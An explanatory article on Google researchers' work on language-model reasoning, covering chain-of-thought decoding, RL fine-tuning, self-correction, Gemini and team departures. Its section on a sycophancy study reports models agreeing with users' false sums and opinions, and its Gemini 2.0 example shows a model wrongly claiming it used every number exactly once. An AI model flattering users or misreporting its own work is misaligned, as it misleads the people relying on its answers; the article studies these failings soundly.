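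Little public evidence shows how much commercial systems use voting. Zhou pointed to OpenAI's published results for o1, its 2024 reasoning model, which improved considerably when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 samples. But a benchmark result doesn't show that a product uses voting on ordinary questions. In research, voting remains common. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats majority-vote accuracy as a standard measure alongside single-answer accuracy. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) builds on majority voting to produce structured models that must obey fixed constraints, and rejects as unsuitable for this task any extensions of voting that rely only on a language model.

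### Chain-of-thought decoding

Self-consistency still needs a prompt that gets the model to write steps. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested whether models would write steps without such a prompt. They gave the model only the question, between the labels "Q:" and "A:", and took the ten most probable first tokens. They then continued each token with greedy decoding to get ten different responses.

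In Zhou's example, the speaker has three apples, the speaker's father has two more than the speaker, and the question is how many they have together. Greedy decoding starts with "5" and gives "5 apples", which counts only the father's apples. If the response starts with "I" instead, the model writes that the father has five apples and that 3 + 5 = 8. Starting with "You" also produces worked steps and the answer 8. "We" leads to 8 without steps, and "The" leads to "The answer is 5".

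To choose among the responses, Wang and Zhou measured how confident the model was in the answer itself. Let the answer have *n* tokens, and let *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) be the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at position *t*. The score is the average gap,

Δ = (1/*n*) Σₜ [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₂(*t*)],

taken over the answer's tokens only. In the apple example, the model hesitates over "5" when it starts with it, but once it has written "3 + 5 =", hardly anything except "8" can follow. Zhou put its confidence in that token at about 98%.

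On a harder problem, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Someone buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. PaLM 2's greedy answer was 60 dollars, as were most of the alternatives, all with gaps below 0.06. Starting from the tenth most likely first token, the model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 64, with a gap of 0.994. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, picking the response with the largest gap gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for picking the response with the highest overall probability.

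The table shows results on the whole GSM8K test set. The lower half adds Kojima and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, and its last row gives the result of summing the gaps of all responses that share an answer, which amounts to a weighted vote.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Vote over 10 samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
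| Step-by-step prompt, greedy decoding | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, vote over 10 samples | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, chain-of-thought decoding | 48.4% | 87.0% |

PaLM 2's 63.2% is close to the 67.8% that a fine-tuned version scored with greedy decoding. Voting without a prompt did poorly because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer. Chain-of-thought decoding looks less impressive as a practical method, though. With PaLM 2, the step-by-step prompt did better on its own and needed one response instead of ten. The method also requires a program to locate the answer in each response, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the gap is a less precise guide when answers are open-ended. The method is mainly valuable as evidence about what models can do without prompting or fine-tuning.

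### Are pretrained models "ready to reason"?

Zhou drew a strong conclusion from this work, telling his audience that pretrained models are "ready to reason" and need only decoding. On this view, the model can already produce good responses, and prompting and fine-tuning only move them to the top of its ranking.

His paper with Wang supports a narrower claim. They found correct paths mainly for problems that take one or two steps, and few for longer ones. When the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, chain-of-thought decoding raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with three possible flips accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%. On long calculations, the model tended to work from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou concluded that examples in the prompt do teach the model something on such artificial tasks.

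RL fine-tuning trains a model on its own solutions and rewards those that a verifier accepts. This again raised the question of whether training gives a model new abilities or brings out existing ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* samples is correct. A large *k* therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all.

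The trained models were better with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead with 128 samples. In a separate experiment, training raised single-sample accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but also made them lose some rarer ones. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems it could solve.

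The base models could have been guessing, since a wrong chain can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They had less evidence that base models would plausibly write the trained models' solutions, because they measured the probability of those solutions under the base model for only two competition problems. Their main experiments also covered only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they did not determine whether much longer training would change the result.

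Several replies argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others, so the gains did not show in the overall score. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow a model's abilities and prolonged training expands them. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training on simple subtasks lets a model build complex solutions that it did not produce before.

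*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile the findings. In tests on three small models, RL fine-tuning could fail even when a model had mastered every individual skill, because if it never sampled a complete solution, there was nothing to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills made complete solutions appear occasionally, and RL fine-tuning then produced large gains.

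The dispute is partly about what "new" means. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so every solution is "already there" if one draws enough samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds that it is usually unclear whether a behaviour was absent from the base model, merely improbable, or present in its training data. Pass@*k* also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct sample. Voting will not select an answer that appears once in 256 samples. For a user without a verifier, a model that gives this answer most of the time is much more capable than the base model, even if the base model could in principle have produced it.

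"Ready to reason" seems right for short problems of familiar kinds but too strong as a general claim. RL fine-tuning appears mostly to make rare solutions common and, under some conditions, to add solutions the base model would almost never find.

### Asking a model to check its own work

If a model can recognise its mistakes, reviewing one answer could take less computation than sampling forty. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this kind of self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues, with Zhou as last author, found that some of these gains depended on information a user would not have. The earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer and further attempts could only help.

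Huang and colleagues removed this help. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
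| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy had risen to 84.3% when the correct answers were used to decide when it should stop revising. Without them, it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, probably because being asked to look for problems led it to choose another option. All models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so the smaller drops could partly be noise. Still, none of the review prompts tested on GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 raised accuracy on GSM8K.

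They also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. Debate improved on a single answer, but not on self-consistency, which takes a vote, with the same number of responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency 88.2%. Huang and colleagues argue that debate is a kind of vote in which the models do the counting. In another case, self-correction helped because the initial prompt was poor. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that the text must include all of them. When the first prompt also included this requirement, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

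In programming, by contrast, a computer can run the code and report what went wrong. Xinyun Chen, joint first author of the self-correction paper, had used such feedback a few months earlier in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a model write a program, explain it line by line and revise it, using the results of any available tests. They allowed ten rounds, though most successful repairs took no more than three.

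The gains were largest when the model was given test results. In translating programs from C++ to Python, GPT-4 rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with tests and explanations, but to at most 78.4% when it could not run the code. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the prompt contained all ten tests for each problem, so a program that passed them was very likely correct. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, offers a fairer comparison because the model was given one test and two stayed hidden. GPT-4 improved there from 72.8% to 80.6% with test feedback, and to 76.4% without running anything. Models could sometimes improve code by reviewing it without running it, but much less reliably. OpenAI's Codex dropped from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged its own programs right or wrong.

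*Debug like a Human* (2024), by another team, largely confirmed the benefit. Self-debugging with explanations improved GPT-3.5 by 3.6 to 7.3 points on three benchmarks. StarCoder, a weaker model, improved on two of them but lost 0.6 points on the third.

The 2023 results on self-correction concern models that were asked separately to review a finished answer. Newer reasoning models often check and revise their steps before they answer. RL fine-tuning can encourage this, since a correction that leads to the right answer earns the reward, but it probably didn't create the behavior. Yue and colleagues found reflective passages in the base models' long solutions, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites other evidence that base models already backtrack and verify. Training seems to have made such checking more frequent and more useful, at least on problems where a verifier could provide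 feedback during training on whether a correction had worked.

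## Training models to reason, and the team's part in Gemini

Zhou called prompting "weird" because nobody shows another person similar solved problems before asking a question, or tells them to think step by step after it. Training can make a model write out its steps without such prompts. In his Stanford lecture, Zhou described the history of this training as a series of fixes to supervised fine-tuning.

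### From human solutions to the model's own

The team got disappointing results from supervised fine-tuning in 2021, and Zhou came to think that the human-written solutions were the problem. He recalled being very surprised when a team member told him that machine-written solutions could be better for training than human ones.

The first fix therefore has the model write the solutions. The developers need only problems with known final answers, not worked solutions. The model attempts each problem, a program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the developers continue supervised fine-tuning on the rest. Zhou credited this idea to STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and three colleagues published in 2022. He said they saw it as a way to save on human labelling, whereas he values it for improving performance.

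Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) also worked without the known answers in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. Xuezhi Wang and Le Hou are co-authors, but Zhou is not. They had PaLM write 32 solutions to each training question, found the most common answer by majority vote, and kept every solution that reached it. Wang and colleagues had suggested this use of voting at the end of the self-consistency paper.

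In one example, a family orders a 10-dollar appetiser and four main courses at 20 dollars each, and tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions give a total of 108 dollars. The third forgets the appetiser and gives 96, so it is left out of the training data. Fine-tuning on solutions selected this way raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting at test time in both cases. Single answers from the fine-tuned model were about as accurate as the original model's votes, so the fine-tuned model had much of the benefit of voting without needing to vote. When a model is consistently wrong about a question, this method can train it on its own mistake. Huang and colleagues found that when the winning answer was wrong, fewer solutions usually supported it, which limits the damage.

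### Rewarding correct answers

A model improved this way can write better solutions, which can serve as new training data. Zhou said repeating the process is essentially what people now call RL fine-tuning. The last version of the process on his slides also makes wrong solutions less likely.

He explained the advantage over human solutions with a basic principle of machine learning, that one should directly optimise what one wants. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of texts that somebody else wrote. RL fine-tuning maximises the expected reward

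𝔼[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* sampled from *p*_θ(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is a problem, *y* is a solution that the model writes and *R* measures the quality of the solution. For maths problems, *R* can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in self-consistency, the training program estimates the average from samples. To improve the model, it follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises the expected reward fastest:

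∇𝔼[*R*] = 𝔼[*R*(*x*, *y*) ∇log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*)].

With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong solutions drop out of the formula, and each correct one affects training just as it would in supervised fine-tuning. This is why training on the model's own correct solutions is so close to reinforcement learning. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged but means that wrong solutions also affect training. If three of ten solutions are correct and the constant is 0.3, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.7 and each wrong one a weight of −0.3, so training makes the wrong ones less likely. Zhou saw nothing magical in this and said he avoids talk of "incentivising" a model to think.

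Zhou's example of RL fine-tuning was *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a ByteDance method tested on two small models. Each model first had a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote its own solutions and received a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 for no answer. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. The table shows GSM8K scores for solutions in ordinary language from four methods trained on the same questions.

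| Training method | Galactica (6.7 billion) | CodeLlama (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7% | 43.6% |
| Adding the model's own correct solutions once | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| Adding new correct solutions throughout training | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| ReFT | 48.1% | 53.3% |

GPT-3.5 wrote the worked solutions for the supervised training, so these results don't directly test Zhou's claim that a model's own solutions are better than human ones.

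### Who thought of it first

Zhou said that a member of his team invented RL fine-tuning, but he did not name the person or give a date. He also said he believed that several institutions had found such a simple idea independently, and that the earliest academic publication on it he had noticed was ReFT, from January 2024.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) described reinforcement learning on GSM8K answers 14 months before ReFT. The work came from DeepMind, which was then separate from Google Brain but is now part of the same company as Zhou. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept the ones with correct answers, the model trained on those, and the cycle ran for five rounds. Starting from only five worked examples, this cut the error rate from 41.5% to 23.5%, with voting in both cases. Fine-tuning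 on the thousands of human solutions in GSM8K gave 22.3%.

*Agent Q* (2024) lists STaR and three other papers from 2022 to 2024 that train models on filtered samples, which fits Zhou's belief in independent discovery. The closest early paper by members of his team, published by Huang and colleagues in October 2022, used a single round and no known answers. A colleague of Zhou's may well have had the full idea early, but the publications don't establish that the team had it first.

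### The verifier and the algorithm

Zhou's main practical advice was that in RL fine-tuning, a reliable verifier matters most and matters much more than the choice of algorithm. He mentioned the many variants of PPO, the algorithm that ReFT uses, and invited anyone who had found one variant significantly better than another to tell him.

The ReFT results support this only in part. The last two methods in the table above used the same check of the final answer, but ReFT also learned from wrong solutions and penalised drift. These additions made almost no difference for Galactica but a difference of nearly nine points for CodeLlama. *Agent Q* likewise reports that training only on filtered samples tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. Zhou's advice seems reasonable for choosing among full reinforcement learning algorithms, but whether an algorithm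 learns from mistakes can matter a lot.

There is better evidence that the verifier matters. Uesato and colleagues asked people to check the individual steps in solutions that had reached the right answer. When a trained verifier chose among the model's solutions, 12.4% of the correct answers contained a wrong step if the model had trained on known answers alone, compared with 5.5% if it had trained on a verifier's scores instead. These estimates are noisy, since the raters often disagreed, but they suggest that even a perfect check of the final answer can be a poor way to check the reasoning. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because bad reasoning can easily lead to the right choice. Luong and colleagues suspected this was happening on one multiple-choice benchmark, where ReFT improved Galactica's ordinary-language score by less than 0.1 points.

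Zhou also drew on the serial-computation theorem to recommend training models to write longer chains of thought, instead of just making the models larger. He acknowledged a major limit of RL fine-tuning, which generalises well only on tasks that a program can check.

### Flan and sycophancy

The team's members also worked on supervised training. Flan, Google's instruction-tuning project, included chain-of-thought data in its 2022 version. Zhou, Xuezhi Wang, Xinyun Chen, Le Hou and Quoc Le co-wrote the main paper with Jason Wei, who is listed last. In the abstract of a follow-up paper, which Google Research lists among Zhou's publications, the researchers report that training on a mix of prompts with exemplars, prompts without them and chain-of-thought prompts improved performance by at least 2% in all settings. That gain came from the whole mix, so it doesn't show how much the chains of thought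 contributed.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning also had the unwanted effect of making models more likely to agree with the user. They define sycophancy as tailoring a response to the user's view even when that view is not objectively correct. The first author is Jerry Wei, not Jason Wei, and the last two of the five authors are Zhou and Le.

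Their first test used questions on politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Instruction tuning increased the share of answers that matched the user's stated view by 26.0% on average for the smallest PaLM model. The share also rose with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

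The second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, all the models tended to agree too, even those that otherwise rejected it.

To fix this, Jerry Wei and colleagues generated training examples in which the user's opinion has nothing to do with the truth:

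1. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" is, or is not, positive sentiment.
2. They added an invented person, with a name, an age and a university post, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random.
3. They removed the opinions, asked the model about the claims alone and discarded every example it got wrong. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn to stick to the truth, and may just learn to guess.
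4. They fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on five parts of this data to one part of ordinary instruction data.

The procedure took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards, on questions without a correct answer, the models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the false sums, although the new training data contained no maths. Discarding the claims a model didn't know was essential, since the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without that step. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall.

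The method failed on the smallest model, which ended up agreeing with every false sum. A more serious gap is that the test included only false sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly. The researchers had tried to include true sums, but the models, especially small ones, could not consistently recognise them even without an opinion in the prompt. The results also cover only one prompt format, and the improvement on opinion questions was modest. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, reported that a similar intervention worked on GPT-4o, but the study used only 100 true-or-false questions, so it adds little. The 2023 study is good evidence that an easily made dataset can correct a narrow form of sycophancy, but much weaker evidence about sycophancy in long conversations.

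### Evidence of the team's work in Gemini

Author lists are the firmest evidence of who worked on a model, and they link Zhou most clearly to PaLM, one of Gemini's predecessors. Google Research lists the PaLM paper among his publications, with dozens of co-authors including Jason Wei. In his lecture, Zhou said he had taken the paper on "Let's think step by step" for a joke until he tried the phrase on PaLM. He was shocked when it worked, because he knew how Google had built PaLM and was sure that nobody had prepared it for this trick. The contributor lists in Gemini's technical reports are much longer, and a name there shows that a person contributed something, not that their team built the model's reasoning.

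Google's December 2023 report on Gemini 1.0 documents the use of the team's methods. The largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For each question, Google sampled 32 chains of thought and took the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and the greedy answer otherwise. Greedy answers alone scored 84.0%, so the 90.0% result depended on chain-of-thought prompting and a variant of self-consistency. But any group could use these published methods by then, and the score doesn't show how Google trained the model.

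In December 2024, Google released a "thinking mode" of Gemini 2.0, which wrote a long chain of thought before its answer. Zhou tested it with a puzzle that he thought could not be in the training data, because it involved the coming year. The task was to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each number once, with only addition and multiplication. The model noticed that 2025 is 45 × 45 and answered

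(10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

Zhou called this amazing. He presented it as evidence that a trained model can solve such puzzles in ordinary language, without the exhaustive search of classical AI. But the answer is wrong, because it leaves out the 6. The model even stated that it had used every number exactly once. A correct solution is very close:

(10 × 4 + 5) × (3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

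The model's idea was good, but it failed on a condition that a few lines of code could check, so the example supports Zhou's point about verifiers better than his point about search. It offers little evidence about his team's role, because he was trying out a model that Google had already released.

The most direct statement about the team's part in Gemini comes from Zhou's hosts at Stanford, who said that his team "created core capabilities that powered Gemini's reasoning capabilities". They named no capability, model version or person, and introductions like this often draw on a biography that the speaker supplies. The statement is probably true in some form, since it would be surprising if Google's main reasoning team had contributed nothing to Gemini, but the size of the contribution is unclear.

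Some of Google's best-known reasoning results came from other groups. Thang Luong has led a separate team, Superhuman Reasoning, since 2024, according to his Google Research profile. (He is not the Luong who co-wrote ReFT.) The profile credits that team with AlphaGeometry, a system that combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and with the gold medal standard that Gemini Deep Think reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yi Tay, who set up Google DeepMind's Singapore office with Le, co-led the modelling for the Deep Think system. Le also co-wrote the AlphaGeometry paper and worked with several of these groups, so his name on a paper doesn't reliably show which group did the work.

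### Where the members went

Jason Wei left for OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Meta. Zhou followed him there, apparently in about February 2026. That date comes from a change to Zhou's LinkedIn profile that was noticed only in June. In August, the newsletter AINews (2026) counted him among Google's prominent departures, without giving a date or destination.

Le left Google that same month. He has started a company, Discovery Loop, with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in it. Xuezhi Wang and Xinyun Chen still have profiles on Google Research's website, but the profiles are undated, so they are weak evidence that either still works there.

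Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of offers from rivals, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. None of them spoke about Zhou, whose reasons for leaving are not public. Nolan also describes tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, which the Financial Times had reported in April 2025. Most of the evidence about the team's earlier work comes from its papers, so rules like these make it harder to find out who did what on recent Gemini models.

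### Zhou's expectations in 2025

At the end of his April 2025 lecture, Zhou predicted that all benchmarks would soon be saturated, meaning that models would score too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. The prediction has held up well. The Olympiad result came within months, and models have since largely solved many benchmarks that were hard at the time, though not all of them.

He was more sceptical about programming. He called the models good coding assistants, but said people who expected AI to solve programming within a few years were thinking of competitions, whereas everyday programmers also have to care about design, readability and working with others. His forecast looks too cautious now that AI agents write much of the code at leading AI companies and often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. His reasoning holds up better, because tests can show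 that a program works but not that other people will find it easy to maintain.

He said the next big problem was tasks without a single checkable answer, such as creative writing, and wished that researchers would spend more time on them and less on new algorithms. This follows from his view of the verifier. His prediction is harder to assess because he gave no date or measure of success. He also hoped for real applications, and wondered aloud whether anyone really needed the current systems or just used them for fun.

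When an audience member asked what children should learn if AI was going to automate most jobs within a few years, Zhou asked who believed that artificial general intelligence would arrive in five years. He then recalled a panel at a machine learning conference the year before, where someone had asked what the scariest thing in the next few years would be. Other panellists spoke about the risks of AI, but Zhou said he was most afraid of another AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse, because he would lose his job. He was at least partly joking, and the answer is too little to establish his views on AI safety, but he also gave a serious reason for the worry: he saw many limitations in the current approach. So far, people in his position have been in high demand, and Nolan compares the market for AI researchers to a professional sports draft.
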